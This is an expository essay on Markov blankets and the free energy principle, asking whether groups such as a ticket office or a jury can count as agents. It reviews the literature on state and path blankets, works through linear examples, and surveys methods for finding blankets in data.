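Someone with a complete record of what Anna and Ben perceived of the customers and how they responded could learn nothing more about the customers by reading the notes or questioning Chloe, provided the three employees had no private knowledge of the customers to begin with. The office therefore has a path blanket, which is a blanket that holds given the full record. It has no state blanket, which would have to hold given only the present moment, because the seating plan contains the name of a customer who left an hour ago and whom Anna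 no longer sees or hears.

The recipe as it stands has a problem, because E1 may not ensure the group blanket as De Vries claims. E1 concerns who can influence whom, but he defines the independence of inside and outside through the steady-state density, which describes the system at a single moment. Biehl and colleagues had shown for single agents that a permitted pattern of influence does not guarantee that kind of independence. Because people remember things, anyone applying the recipe to them should check for independence given the boundary's history.

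### How the conditions break

E1 seems easy to satisfy because people can't read each other's minds, but it is hard to decide what faces outward. Suppose Chloe also belongs to a choir, where one of the company's regular customers tells her whether he plans to travel on Friday. Given only the desk and telephone records, the chance that he will travel is 50%, and what he tells Chloe is right 80% of the time. Chloe's internal state then carries about 0.28 bits of information about the customer that the group's boundary lacks, so the boundary fails as a Markov blanket.

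We can repair the office's blanket by adding what Chloe hears and says at the choir to the office's outward-facing states. But she is equally a member of the choir, so a blanket around the choir would also have her mind on the inside. No boundary can then separate the two groups, because Chloe is in both. Cells are nested inside organs and organs inside bodies, but most people belong to several groups at once, none of which contains the others.

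Outsiders can also access the medium between members. If a customer leans over the desk and reads the notes in the tray, information passes between the inside and the outside without going through any member's outward-facing senses or actions. The chain in E1 describes how members reach each other and does not exclude this, so the recipe also requires that only members can access the medium.

E2 fails when members exchange information as fast as they think. Suppose Anna needs time to work out what a note means for her, and the distance between her current view and her settled view shrinks to 37% of its size every minute. If a note arrives every ten minutes, her view has practically settled before the next one comes, and an observer can describe her by her settled views alone. If a note arrives every minute, more than a third of the distance remains when the next one comes, so her settled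 view is a poor summary of her state and the observer has to follow her thinking in detail.

The boundary between the office and its customers can survive this, because faster notes don't open any new channel to the outside. The observer may lose the simpler description, but a group can have slow variables even when its members react to each other quickly. The rowers in a racing boat adjust to one another within a single stroke, while the speed of the boat changes much more gradually. E2 is therefore one way to get a simple description of a group, and a group that fails it may still be an agent. It would be odd to require E2, since a close-knit crew could then fail because it coordinates well, while people who barely communicate could pass.

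The averaging that E2 permits can also damage a good boundary. Suppose two customers are each equally likely to want Friday or Saturday, and Anna's detailed record contains both requests. An observer simplifies the record by keeping only the number of Friday requests. Half the time that number is one, and then Chloe's seating plan reveals one more bit of information by showing which customer asked for Friday. The simplified boundary therefore leaks half a bit on average, although the detailed one leaks nothing. Summarizing the internal states alone can't cause such a leak. De Vries does not specify which averages to take, so an investigator has to test the independence again after simplifying.

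E3 fails for groups that dissolve when their task ends. A jury begins without a verdict, moves towards one and then disbands, so its states have no stable distribution. Studying only an afternoon on which little changed would leave out the progress towards a verdict that is the jury's job. The whole court system, in which new juries form all the time, may well have a steady state, but then the candidate agent is the court system rather than the jury.

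Kirchhoff and colleagues deal with a similar problem in insects. Most of a caterpillar's body breaks down inside the pupa before the butterfly forms, so no single arrangement of boundaries lasts. Following the philosopher Andy Clark, they treat the entire life cycle as what maintains itself. A jury has no such next stage. It is also one of the more convincing examples of a group that decides as a unit, so excluding it is a weakness of E3.

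### A boundary without a goal

Some groups that should fail the conditions also meet them. One example is the tenants of an apartment building who hardly know each other. They affect one another through noise on the stairs and badly parked bicycles, so the influence goes through their boundaries. Each tenant forms an opinion of the neighbours faster than the neighbours change their habits, and the arrangement may stay much the same for years. If we count the building's street-facing contacts as outward and the stairwell as the medium, the tenants satisfy E1, E2 and E3 about as well as the ticket office does, but as a group they aren't trying to do anything.

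None of the three conditions requires the group to have a goal, let alone one that its members lack. De Vries sketches a team of three football robots that balances "collective goals" against uncertainty about the opponent's strategy, but he presents it as a schematic illustration rather than a derivation. Each robot has a preference prior, and nothing in the recipe combines these into a prior for the team. In the ticket office, Anna may want to sell every seat while Ben wants to keep one free for emergencies. The office could follow Anna, follow Ben, compromise or let the owner decide, and E1 to E3 allow all four.

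De Vries argues that planning emerges from nesting. Random fluctuations in the members tend to cancel out in a large group, so the group responds to its surroundings almost deterministically. The remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and the group can act to reduce it. He concludes that this produces both goal-directed and exploratory behaviour.

The cancelling depends on the members' errors being independent. If they are, the average of 100 members has a typical error one tenth of an individual's. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is about half an individual's, and adding more members hardly reduces it. Committees whose members read the same newspapers may have correlated errors of this kind. Predictable behaviour is also weak evidence of a goal, since a vending machine responds to coins almost deterministically.

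*The Problem of Meaning* requires the parts of a nested system to enable each other. One part enables another if its actions bring about the sensory states that the other needs to remain viable. An animal's heart and lungs would meet this requirement, but the tenants would not. The restriction is useful, but parts can depend on each other without having a common goal. Fig trees need fig wasps to pollinate them, and the wasps need figs to breed in, yet the pair has no obvious goal of its own. Kirchhoff and colleagues also require an autonomous system to have more than a blanket. It must be able to infer the results of its possible actions, which E1 to E3 do not require either.

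In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) characterise an agent by its "cognitive light cone", roughly the extent in space and time of the largest goals it can pursue. A goal here is a state that a system works to reach or restore, and the system need not be aware of it. A single cell regulates conditions over a few thousandths of a millimetre and some minutes. When cells share information electrically, the network they form can store a much larger target, such as the shape of a limb, and an axolotl's cells will rebuild the limb after an injury.

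Pezzulo and Levin's most telling example is the kidney tubule of the newt. Normally, eight to ten cells form the wall of the tube. When experimenters produced newts with extra copies of the genome, the cells grew larger, and fewer of them formed the same structure. When the cells were extremely large, a single cell bent around itself to leave the channel in the middle. The member cells had to behave differently to produce the same tube, as one would expect if the tissue were working towards that result rather than repeating a fixed routine. They define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they trace to William James.

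We could look for something similar in the ticket office. If Ben falls ill, Anna and Chloe might rearrange their work so that the office still never sells the same seat twice. This would be good evidence that someone is pursuing the goal of avoiding double bookings, but not that the office has a goal its members lack, because Anna and Chloe may each have that goal themselves. This explanation is implausible for the newt, since a single cell is unlikely to have any conception of a kidney. People can understand and adopt almost any goal their group might have, so it is much harder to show that a goal belongs to the group alone.

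## How common Markov blankets are

The ticket office and the tenants both have group blankets, although only the office looks at all like an agent. A test for blankets could still be useful if most groups failed it, since it would narrow the candidates before anyone had to look for goals. Critics of the free energy principle disagree about whether most groups would fail. Some argue that nearly everything has a blanket, so having one means very little, while others argue that hardly anything alive has one, so the principle doesn't apply to the things its proponents most want to explain.

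Both complaints have some merit, but they apply to different definitions. Exact state blankets are rare, while path blankets, which are defined using the boundary's whole history, are very hard to avoid.

### Three variables

Take three variables, x1, x2 and x3, with x2 as the candidate blanket between the outer two. They follow the equation

dx = −Ax dt + √2 dW,

where x is the list of all three and dW is random noise, independent for each variable. The matrix A describes how fast each variable decays towards zero and how strongly it responds to the others. The steady state is a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix Σ solves AΣ + ΣAᵀ = 2I. In a Gaussian distribution, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse matrix H = Σ⁻¹ is zero.

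Suppose first that neighbours influence each other equally, as three metal blocks in contact would:

```
       1   −½    0
A =   −½    1   −½
       0   −½    1
```

Because A is symmetric, the solution is Σ = A⁻¹, so H equals A. The corner entry of H is zero because x1 and x3 have no direct link. They are therefore independent given the present value of x2, which makes x2 a state blanket.

Now let the influence run one way, from x1 to x2 to x3, with unit decay and unit coupling:

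```
       1    0    0               1    1/2   1/4
A =   −1    1    0        Σ =   1/2   3/2   7/8
       0   −1    1              1/4   7/8   15/8
```

The outer variables, x1 and x3, have a covariance of 1/4. Their shared dependence on the present value of x2 accounts for (1/2)(7/8)/(3/2) = 7/24, leaving −1/24. Rescaled, this gives a partial correlation, the correlation that remains once x2 is known, of about −0.04. So x2 is not a state blanket, even though no link joins x1 to x3.

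The delay explains the negative sign. x3 takes time to respond to x2, so it reflects where x2 was a little earlier. If x2 is at zero now and x1 is high, x2 is probably rising and was probably below zero a moment ago, so x3 is probably low. Someone who knew the whole history of x2 would learn nothing more about x3 from x1. x2 is therefore a path blanket in the one-way chain.

The leak here is only about 0.001 bits, but it depends heavily on the coupling strength. Halving the coupling shrinks the partial correlation to about −0.003, while tripling the coupling gives −0.36.

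x1 and x3 also become independent given the boundary's present state if we add a fourth variable to the boundary as a record of the past. This variable keeps a running average of x2, with weights that fade at the rate at which x3 decays. The ticket office, which has a path blanket but no state blanket, would likewise acquire a state blanket if Anna and Ben kept a complete log of their dealings with customers and an observer counted the log as part of the boundary. But it would be strange if the office's status as an agent depended on whether they kept a log.

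Other ways of connecting the three variables give different results. The table shows the partial correlation between x1 and x3, with unit coupling except in the first row:

| Connections | Given the present value of x2 | Given the history of x2 up to now |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours influence each other equally (strength ½) | 0 | −0.05 |
| x1 → x2 → x3 | −0.04 | 0 |
| x1 ← x2 → x3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| x1 → x2 ← x3 | −0.14 | −0.15 |

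In the third row, both outer variables still reflect what x2 did earlier, so they are correlated. The fourth row works like the burglar alarm example. If x2 has risen quickly and x1 was low, x3 was probably high, and knowing the history of x2 makes this inference easier. In the symmetric case, both effects are present and cancel exactly given the present value of x2. Conditioning on the history of x2 removes only the first effect, so the three blocks have a state blanket but no path blanket.

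This qualifies a claim by Beck and Ramstead, who infer a path blanket from the absence of direct interaction between inside and outside. The inference fails when the same boundary variable responds to both sides, which their equations allow. Dividing the boundary into sensory and active states makes the inference valid if internal states don't influence sensory states, external states don't influence active states, and each variable has its own noise. The row of four blocks in the earlier example meets these conditions, because each of its two boundary blocks touches only one of the outer ones, and it has both kinds of blanket.

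### Blankets away from equilibrium

The complaint that blankets are rare has its best support in work on state blankets. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems like the ones above, but with external, sensory, active and internal parts of any size. They assumed weak coupling, which let them calculate the entry of H that links inside and outside as a series of ever smaller terms. With one variable of each kind and unit noise, the first term that can differ from zero is

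H_xs ≈ −¼ (C_xy C_sy + C_xu C_su).

The letters x, y, u and s stand for the external, sensory, active and internal blocks, and C_xy is how strongly y influences x. Each product describes a boundary variable that influences both sides, as in the third row of the table. For example, a spoken word affects the listener, and the speaker remembers saying it. After the sound fades, speaker and listener still share information that is no longer in the boundary's present state.

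The blanket is exact only if these products are zero or happen to cancel. They are zero in a loop where all influence runs in one direction, but smaller terms remain and become important as the coupling grows. If the coupling is perfectly symmetric, the blanket holds at any coupling strength. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that exact blankets appear only for particular combinations of parameters. They also found that the further requirement that no solenoidal flow link the four parts is met only if the parts influence each other symmetrically. They regard this as unrealistic for living things, which depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings.

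The leaks can be small. The formula contains only products of two couplings, so if every coupling is 0.1, the entry is about −0.005. A biologist could reasonably treat a boundary with leaks this small as a blanket for most purposes.

The later paper by Aguilera and colleagues used conditional mutual information to look for blankets in two nonlinear systems. The first was a pair of Lorenz systems, the chaotic equations Friston also used in his simulated soup. Each had three variables, and they affected each other only through one variable on each side. An earlier paper by Friston and others had found a blanket between them, but only after replacing the true distribution with a Gaussian one. Aguilera and colleagues instead ran ten million trajectories from random starting points and estimated the distribution with a histogram of 25 bins per variable. The conditional mutual information was clearly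 above zero for the coupled pair and close to zero for an uncoupled pair.

That histogram has about 244 million cells, many more than there were trajectories, so the estimate is rough. But the uncoupled pair went through the same procedure, so the procedure alone is unlikely to have produced the difference.

The second system was an Ising model, a network of units that are each either up or down. At each step, one unit changes or keeps its state with a probability that depends on the units connected to it. Aguilera and colleagues used six units, which have only 64 possible joint states, so they could calculate the probabilities exactly. They compared a network with equal, symmetric couplings to 10,000 networks with random, asymmetric ones. They measured distance from equilibrium by entropy production, which indicates how easily a recording of the system can be told from the same recording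 in reverse.

The symmetric network had zero entropy production and a perfect blanket. In the asymmetric networks, conditional mutual information tended to rise with entropy production, especially near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour. This is awkward for the free energy principle because living things are far from equilibrium. If the pattern holds generally, a metal block that has settled to room temperature is a better candidate for an exact state blanket than a dog. But these networks had only six variables, and the paper leaves open whether larger systems behave differently.

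### Large systems with few connections

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, answer the linear analysis with an exact condition for Gaussian steady states. Suppose that an internal variable μ has no direct influence on an external variable η. The two are then independent given everything else exactly when

Σ_i Q_ηi H_iμ = 0,

where the sum runs over every variable except η, and Q is the solenoidal part of the flow from the earlier derivation. The condition compares two lists of numbers. One describes how η circulates together with the other variables, and the other describes how those variables depend statistically on μ. In the one-way chain, the sum has two terms of opposite sign, with sizes 0.220 and 0.183. They almost cancel, and the remaining 0.037 is the leak.

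A system can therefore be far from equilibrium and still have a Markov blanket. Heins and Da Costa show that a blanket is guaranteed if the inside and outside don't directly influence each other and the circulation stays within each of the four parts. Circulation between the parts can leave the system without a blanket.

They also give a reason to expect the sum to be zero in large systems. If each variable interacts with only a few others, both lists consist mostly of zeros, and a term in the sum is non-zero only where both lists have a non-zero entry. Suppose each list has five non-zero entries in random places. The probability that the two lists have no non-zero entries in the same place is 1 in 252 for lists of 10 entries and about 97.5% for lists of 1,000.

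But a blanket requires every internal variable to be independent of every external one, and the number of these pairs grows with the system. A system of 1,000 variables might have 100 inside, 100 on the boundary and 800 outside, which makes 80,000 pairs. If 2.5% of them are not independent, that is still about 2,000 pairs. The total number of such failures can rise as the system grows, even as their share shrinks. Heins and Da Costa say that how rare blankets are depends on which systems one assumes to be typical. They expect short-range interactions to make blankets more likely, since an inner cell and a distant object would have few neighbours in common.

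Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, accepts that exact blankets are too strict a requirement and defines a weaker kind. He adds up the sums from the condition above over all pairs of internal and external variables and calls the total the "blanket index". An exact blanket requires an index of zero, but a weak blanket only requires a small one. Only the variables an observer wants to measure matter, on some suitable timescale. For example, we can treat body temperature as a property of a person even though the person constantly exchanges air and water with the environment.

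His main result concerns systems with many variables, several timescales and a steady state. He argues that almost all such systems have a weak blanket at some timescale, because fast exchanges average out when one looks at slow variables. "Almost all" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a system picked at random from the class has zero probability of being an exception.

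How much this result shows depends on the class of systems it covers. Sakthivadivel assumes that the systems already have a certain sparsity, and defends that assumption on physical grounds. He also says that in large systems whose parts mix strongly and have long-range correlations, the blankets around those parts can be extremely weak. Human groups may often be like this, because distance does not limit who affects whom as it does for molecules. Two colleagues can both be in touch with the same person on another continent, for example.

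Sakthivadivel also sketches a more general argument that two systems without a blanket would mix until their statistics were the same, and so would not be two systems. But two systems can be distinguishable without having a blanket. If two gauges are directly linked, and one fluctuates around 0 while the other fluctuates around 100, they are easy to tell apart even though nothing between them makes them independent.

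### The Markov blanket trick

Raja and colleagues (2021) turn the rarity of blankets into an argument against the principle in *The Markov blanket trick*. The trick is to describe something as performing inference once one has found a blanket around it. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, replies to them and restates their main argument in three steps:

1. If the free energy principle can describe a system, the system has a Markov blanket.
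2. Some interesting systems have no Markov blanket.
3. Therefore the principle cannot describe those systems.

Ramstead agrees that the conclusion follows but rejects the second premise. He cites Sakthivadivel's proof and claims that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have blankets "in the appropriate sense". He thinks weak blankets may also help with one of the critics' examples, the candle flame, whose boundary keeps changing and whose material is constantly replaced. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, which he wrote with Sakthivadivel and others, likewise holds that any large enough system is bound to have at least a weak blanket, but it grants that in some of the more interesting cases the boundary is not strictly a Markov blanket.

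The reply works only if "blanket" means the same thing in the first two steps. The earlier derivation of beliefs from a boundary used exact independence in the steady state. If the blankets that nearly everything has are weak, proponents have to show that the derivation still holds when there are small departures from independence, and say how small they must be. The derivation has a problem even with exact blankets, since the beliefs it attributes to a system can be wrong by any amount.

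Ramstead gives a better reply near the end. He concedes that the critics are largely right about the limitations of the version based on steady-state densities, but points out that it is only one version of the principle. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes another that deals with whole histories and needs no steady state. The second premise is much harder to defend for path blankets, because a suitable pattern of influence guarantees a blanket, however strong the couplings are and however far the system is from equilibrium. The best defence against the complaint that blankets are rare therefore depends on adopting a definition that makes them ubiquitous.

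### What abundance costs

The consequence for groups is inferred from the path result, and the result's proponents do not claim it themselves. The inference concerns agents that interact only through their boundaries. Each agent's internal and active states respond only to its own states, and its internal states influence only its own internal and active states. Its sensory states respond to its boundary and the outside. Each variable has its own noise, and the agents start without private information about one another.

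The probability of a complete history is then a product of factors, one for each variable, and each factor contains only that variable and the ones it responds to. For any subset of the agents, fixing the full histories of the members' sensory and active states leaves no factor that contains both their internal states and anything outside the group. The product therefore splits into a part for the inside and a part for the outside, which is the condition for a path blanket.

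This derivation holds for any choice of agents. Ten agents give 1,013 candidate groups of two or more (2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, minus the empty set and the ten individuals), and each agent belongs to 511 of them. Twenty agents give more than a million candidates.

If the ten agents are passengers on a railway platform, they presumably form no collective agent. Yet the three passengers in red coats have a group blanket, and so do the other seven. The cells of a dog also pass the test, as they should, but so does any random third of them, provided the cells meet the same conditions.

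Requiring a boundary with no superfluous members doesn't rule out any of the 1,013 groups, because one can remove unnecessary variables from any finite blanket until only necessary ones remain. The size of the boundary is more informative. The ticket office has ten sensory and active variables in total, but the four that face customers are enough to shield the three employees together. Anna and Ben without Chloe need eight, because their notes to her now cross the boundary. The full office therefore has a smaller boundary than the pair, which fits the impression that it is the more natural unit. But a small boundary is at best a sign of isolation, since strangers stuck in a lift also have few contacts with the outside.

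Requiring an exact state blanket would leave fewer candidates, but it wouldn't reliably separate agents from non-agents. The metal blocks pass this test, while a dog probably fails it, because the dog remembers where it buried a bone long after its eyes and muscles have lost any trace of the event.

Beck and Ramstead, who base their own work on path blankets, concede that the bare definition is "too expansive to be of practical use", because even a single small piece of matter has a blanket if it interacts only with its neighbours. Its blanket at a given moment consists of the neighbouring pieces just before, during and just after that moment. The piece has this blanket simply because of how it is connected to its surroundings.

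Beck and Ramstead note that much of the literature tries to limit which blankets count by requiring an object and its blanket to keep the same elements over time. They find this too strict, because it excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, whose burning material changes from moment to moment, and too lax, because it admits any arbitrary stretch of the fuse. The requirement would be just as unhelpful for groups, since it excludes an orchestra that replaces its retiring players and admits any fixed set of passengers. Beck and Ramstead allow blankets to move, which makes them far more numerous still. They then choose among them by a separate principle, a preference for the simplest description of the whole system's dynamics, which they build into an algorithm.

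## Methods for finding blankets in data

Pearl's rule quickly finds the blanket around a chosen set of variables if we already know which variables influence which. An investigator with only a recording of an unfamiliar system knows neither the influences nor which variables to put inside the blanket. Several methods try to recover both from data. They all take shortcuts, which largely determine what each method identifies as an object.

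### Too many candidates

An investigator can label ten recorded variables as inside, boundary or outside in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and twenty variables in about 3.5 billion ways. If the labels can also change over time, there are far too many labellings to check them all. Five objects followed over 100 moments allow about 10¹⁹¹, even if no object can move between inside and outside without first belonging to the boundary.

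Beck and Ramstead note that the general problem of finding blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets stay fixed. So no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the system's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Finding the blanket of a single chosen variable is much easier. *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021) explains that a program can search only the neighbourhood of that variable, and that the blanket is usually small because most real networks have few connections. This helps a doctor who wants to predict blood pressure from as few measurements as possible, but it is less useful for finding groups, because the investigator doesn't know which variables to start from.

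### Reading the partition off the couplings

The older shortcut uses only the strength of the couplings between variables. Friston's analysis of his simulated soup was an early version, and *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) describes a more general one:

1. Estimate how strongly each variable influences the rate of change of every other variable.
2. Take the variable with the densest couplings and make it internal, together with the variables most strongly coupled to it.
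3. Use Pearl's rule to find the blanket around these internal variables.
4. Set the internal variables and their blanket aside as one "particle", and repeat with the remaining variables until every variable belongs to a particle.

In *Parcels and particles* (2021), Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues applied this procedure to a brain scan of one person watching moving dots. They grouped 1,024 small regions into 57 particles. To move to a larger scale, they discarded each particle's internal variables and kept only the slowest patterns of activity in its blanket, which became the variables for the next round. That round produced five particles, and the following round produced one.

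The procedure leaves some important choices to the investigator. Friston and colleagues set the number of internal variables by hand, at one per particle in the first round of grouping. One of the resulting particles had 73 blanket variables around its single internal variable. The procedure also continues until it has assigned every variable to a group, so it cannot be used to show that a system contains no groups. It relies on the assumption that a lack of direct coupling makes inside and outside independent, which Aguilera and colleagues showed can be false.

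Zarghami (2026), in *Multiscale parcellation of dynamic causal models of the brain*, addresses these problems using the same scan. The method starts with the whole network and looks for the split into two parts where removing the connections between them worsens a model of the data least. It accepts the split only if the model worsens clearly less than it does for the best split of comparable random networks. Even 71 regions can be split in about 10²¹ ways, so Zarghami used a fast approximation instead of trying them all. The method kept dividing the brain network over ten scales, until the remaining parts no longer passed the test.

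Zarghami also checked whether the boundaries worked as blankets. In a network of 71 regions, the evidence favoured independence between the parts given their boundary, although it was weak for a few pairs of regions. The check used correlations from the fitted model, so it relies on that model's assumption that connections are linear, bidirectional and mostly local. This is still an improvement for anyone who wants a test, because a network can fail either step. The parts it finds are pieces of one brain, and the method does not identify them as agents.

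### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead object that methods based on couplings don't account for what a system is doing. They demonstrate this with a simulated Newton's cradle, a desk toy with five balls hanging in a row. When a ball swings in at one end, a ball swings out at the other. A static method based on the forces between the balls always finds one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls are swinging.

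Their own algorithm starts from repeated measurements of many small elements, such as the position and speed of each ball. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive these measurements. Some belong to the environment (x), some to the boundary (b) and some to the object (s). At each moment, every element has one of these three labels, and its measurements depend only on the hidden variables with that label.

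An object can therefore persist while its material changes. For example, cars join a traffic jam at the back and leave it at the front, while the jam moves backwards along the road. The algorithm could label a car as environment, then boundary, then object as it joins the jam, and apply the labels in reverse order as it leaves. The algorithm doesn't allow a label to change directly between environment and object.

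The hidden variables follow linear equations:

```
next x = A_xx x + A_xb b            + noise
next b = A_bx x + A_bb b + A_bs s   + noise
next s =          A_sb b + A_ss s   + noise
```

(Each line also has a constant, omitted here.) The two gaps are blocks of zeros in the table of coefficients, so the environment and the object can influence each other only through the boundary. As the example with three variables showed, this doesn't guarantee a path blanket, but it is what Beck and Ramstead mean by blanket structure.

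An element may also have one of several "roles" within its label, each a different way of responding to the same hidden variables. According to the documentation for *pyDMBD*, the algorithm's software, results are more sensible with a few roles per label, especially for travelling waves.

The algorithm uses provisional labels to estimate the hidden variables, uses those estimates to revise the labels, then adjusts the coefficients and repeats. The result can depend on the starting point, so Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each dataset, with 50 rounds of training each time, and kept the run with the best score.

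That score is negative variational free energy, so the algorithm minimises free energy. The generative model, however, is the investigator's model of the recording. A good score is therefore not evidence that the object has a model of anything. Beck and Ramstead contrast the usual claim that things minimise surprise with their own claim that labelling something as an object minimises the labeller's surprise.

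### Four tests

On Newton's cradle, the algorithm usually labeled the balls in one of two ways. In the most common one, the swinging balls are the object, whichever side they are on, and the balls at rest are the environment. A ball is part of the boundary only during a collision, so most of the time the boundary contains no balls. In the second, the balls at rest form the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

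Beck and Ramstead note that people see the toy both ways, as one pendulum or as two sets of balls that interact. Both answers are therefore reasonable, but they identify different objects in the same balls under the same laws. In the more common answer, the boundary also exists mostly in the model's hidden variables, so an investigator checking whether it shields the object would usually have no ball to measure.

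The second system was a burning fuse. The data gave the temperature, fuel and oxidizer of 200 simulated flames at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. It labelled both the burned and unburned parts of the fuse as environment, but gave them different roles. In this system, runs with less sensible results, such as labelling the burned part behind the flame as the object, had lower scores. Oddly, the environment's hidden variable tracked the flame's position better than the flame's own variable, which mainly reflected the release of heat.

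The third test used the Lorenz equations, which describe a point that circles one of two centres and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled the point as object near the left centre, as environment near the right one, and as boundary in between. Because there is only one element, the object never has an environment around it. Beck and Ramstead sensibly interpret the result as a change of phase, but this means that the label "object" can refer to a period in a single thing's history.

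The last system was Particle Lenia, an artificial life simulation in which particles attract or repel each other depending on distance. A random soup of particles forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating "flagella". Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five:

- the initial disordered state
- a simple membrane
- a complex membrane
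- a disordered nucleus
- a tight nucleus

Several of these are stages of the same part, and none of them is the cell as a whole. Beck and Ramstead were looking for the parts, so this isn't a failure, but it shows a difficulty in using the method to identify collective agents. Each particle can belong to only one object at a time, so the algorithm cannot label a particle as part of both the nucleus and the cell. Identifying a collective agent requires labels at both levels at once. An investigator could run the algorithm again on the objects it has found, but Beck and Ramstead did not try this.

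None of the four systems is a group of agents. The scripts listed for *pyDMBD* include Friston's simulated soup and a flock of birds that splits up, but neither is among the paper's tests.

### Assumed boundaries and simple descriptions

The blocks of zeros are part of the model before it receives any data, so the algorithm would describe any system as if it had a blanket, even passengers on a railway platform. A test would have to fit the same data with and without the zeros and compare the scores. A clearly better score without the zeros would be evidence against the proposed boundary. None of the four experiments includes this comparison.

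Beck and Ramstead select the object by parsimony, an added preference for simple descriptions. This preference is built into the score, which rewards a model for fitting the data but penalises flexibility that the data don't require.

Coin tosses illustrate the penalty for complexity. One model says that a coin is fair, and another treats every possible bias as equally likely. If five of ten tosses come up heads, the fair model gives the exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while the flexible model gives it only 1/2,772 because it puts more of its probability on lopsided results. If nine tosses come up heads, the flexible model does better, with 1/110 against 1/1,024. Likewise, an extra object in the description of a system has to improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

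Preferring simple descriptions would exclude many of the groups that have blankets only because of how their members interact. Treating three passengers in red coats as a unit doesn't make anyone's movements easier to predict, so a simple description would omit it. A traffic jam should qualify as a unit, because a few numbers for its position, length and speed summarise the behaviour of hundreds of cars. A committee whose decisions depend on a long argument among its members may be much less likely to qualify, since predicting its vote could require following each member. Parsimony may therefore favour groups that behave simply over groups that deliberate.

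The result also depends on what the investigator records. An investigator who records only the physical locations of members of a parliament might find clusters around the coffee machines, while one who records their votes would find parties.

Beck and Ramstead think good labels are useful for prediction, generalisation and compressing data. Physicists use the label "proton", for example, because a proton's mass and charge let them predict how it will interact with other things without following the particles inside it. Beck and Ramstead do not claim that the labels have "some kind of metaphysical significance".

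By that standard, the current algorithm is unfinished, since Beck and Ramstead warn that it cannot be relied on for prediction. It treats every nonlinear effect as noise. Without new data, its labels soon drift towards equal probabilities, because the tested version leaves out the general model's rule that the boundary's state affects how labels change. The main evidence for its labels so far is that they mostly match how people see four familiar kinds of system. That is weak support for using it on a disputed case, such as whether a company is an agent, because people's intuitions are part of the dispute.

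### Causal blankets

In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) start with a system divided into two sides and ask which differences in one side's past matter for the other's future. If the two sides are the ticket office and its customers, what a caller does next doesn't depend on whether Chloe updates the seating plan in pencil or ink, but it does depend on whether Ben has just said that Friday is sold out.

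Write v for everything about the staff and w for everything about the customers. Two histories of the staff, v and v′, count as equivalent if

p(next w | past v, past w) = p(next w | past v′, past w)

for every possible history of the customers and every possible next state. Grouping equivalent histories together gives the active variable, which keeps only what makes a difference to the customers. The same procedure in the other direction gives the sensory variable, and the two together form the causal blanket.

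This construction needs no steady state, and it allows the staff to remember things that have left no trace in the boundary's present state. It also finds the sensory and active variables from the data, whereas many other methods require someone to specify them. But Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two sides has a causal blanket, unique except for how its values are labeled. Even the northern and southern halves of a city have one between them, so we can't use its existence to determine whether either side is an agent.

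Rosas and colleagues respond with a measure of how well the blanket accounts for the connection between the two sides. It is the conditional mutual information

I(next v; next w | past v, past w),

which is the information that the two next states share beyond what the past of both sides explains. If this remainder is always zero, the two histories are independent given the blanket, which is then a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense. The larger the remainder, the less accurate it is to describe the two sides as an agent and an environment that perceive and act on each other.

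Suppose two clerks, Anna and Ben, each raise a red or a blue flag every hour. If Anna chooses at random and Ben copies the colour she raised an hour earlier, one bit per hour passes from her to him through the blanket, and the remainder is zero. If both instead follow the same unrecorded coin toss each hour, neither clerk's past flags help predict the other's future flags, but their flags always match, so the remainder is one bit. The sum of the two quantities, which Rosas and colleagues call integrated information, is one bit in both cases, so it can't distinguish copying from a shared hidden cause on its own.

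A remainder can also arise because the investigator measures too rarely, or because the two sides behave as one system that can't be split into influences in each direction. The measure is useful for comparing candidate boundaries, but Ben's copying gets a perfect result even though it involves no goal beyond the copying itself. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is not yet explicitly linked to probabilistic inference, so it does not attribute beliefs to either side.

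An investigator also has to propose the division, which leaves the combinatorial search unsolved. Histories are hard to compare because there are so many possible ones. Ten yes-or-no variables over five steps have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible histories, and no realistic recording would contain more than a tiny fraction of them. In practice, the investigator would have to shorten or simplify the histories and then check that this hasn't removed something important.

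### Searches among simulated agents

Attempts to find agents with methods like these are still small. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes finding the right scale first and then looking for boundaries. The right scale is the one at which the present state gives the most information about the next state, assuming all present states are equally likely.

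For example, suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and it never leaves the fourth. The present state then gives about 0.81 bits about the next one. If we merge the first three states into one, the figure rises to 1 bit, because the merged description is perfectly predictable. The draft argues that natural selection makes the best scale coincide with the scale at which blankets form, but it offers no data. A light switch that stays where it is set also has a predictable two-state description, so predictability at a large scale is not enough to identify an agent.

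*Unsupervised agent discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong with code by Gunnar Zarncke, tests a program on simulated agents, which are simple controllers in a shared environment. The program receives the agents' variables without labels showing which agent each belongs to. It groups variables that carry a lot of information about each other, then checks whether each group has a blanket. The check resembles the remainder in causal blankets, but it uses present states instead of histories and allows a small leak. If the groups fail this check, the program tries again with fewer, larger groups.

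When the agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels that responded the same way to the sun, even though they were in different places and had no effect on each other. Unless the recording was long, the program often mislabeled variables that rarely changed. According to the post, the method cannot yet find agents in real data.

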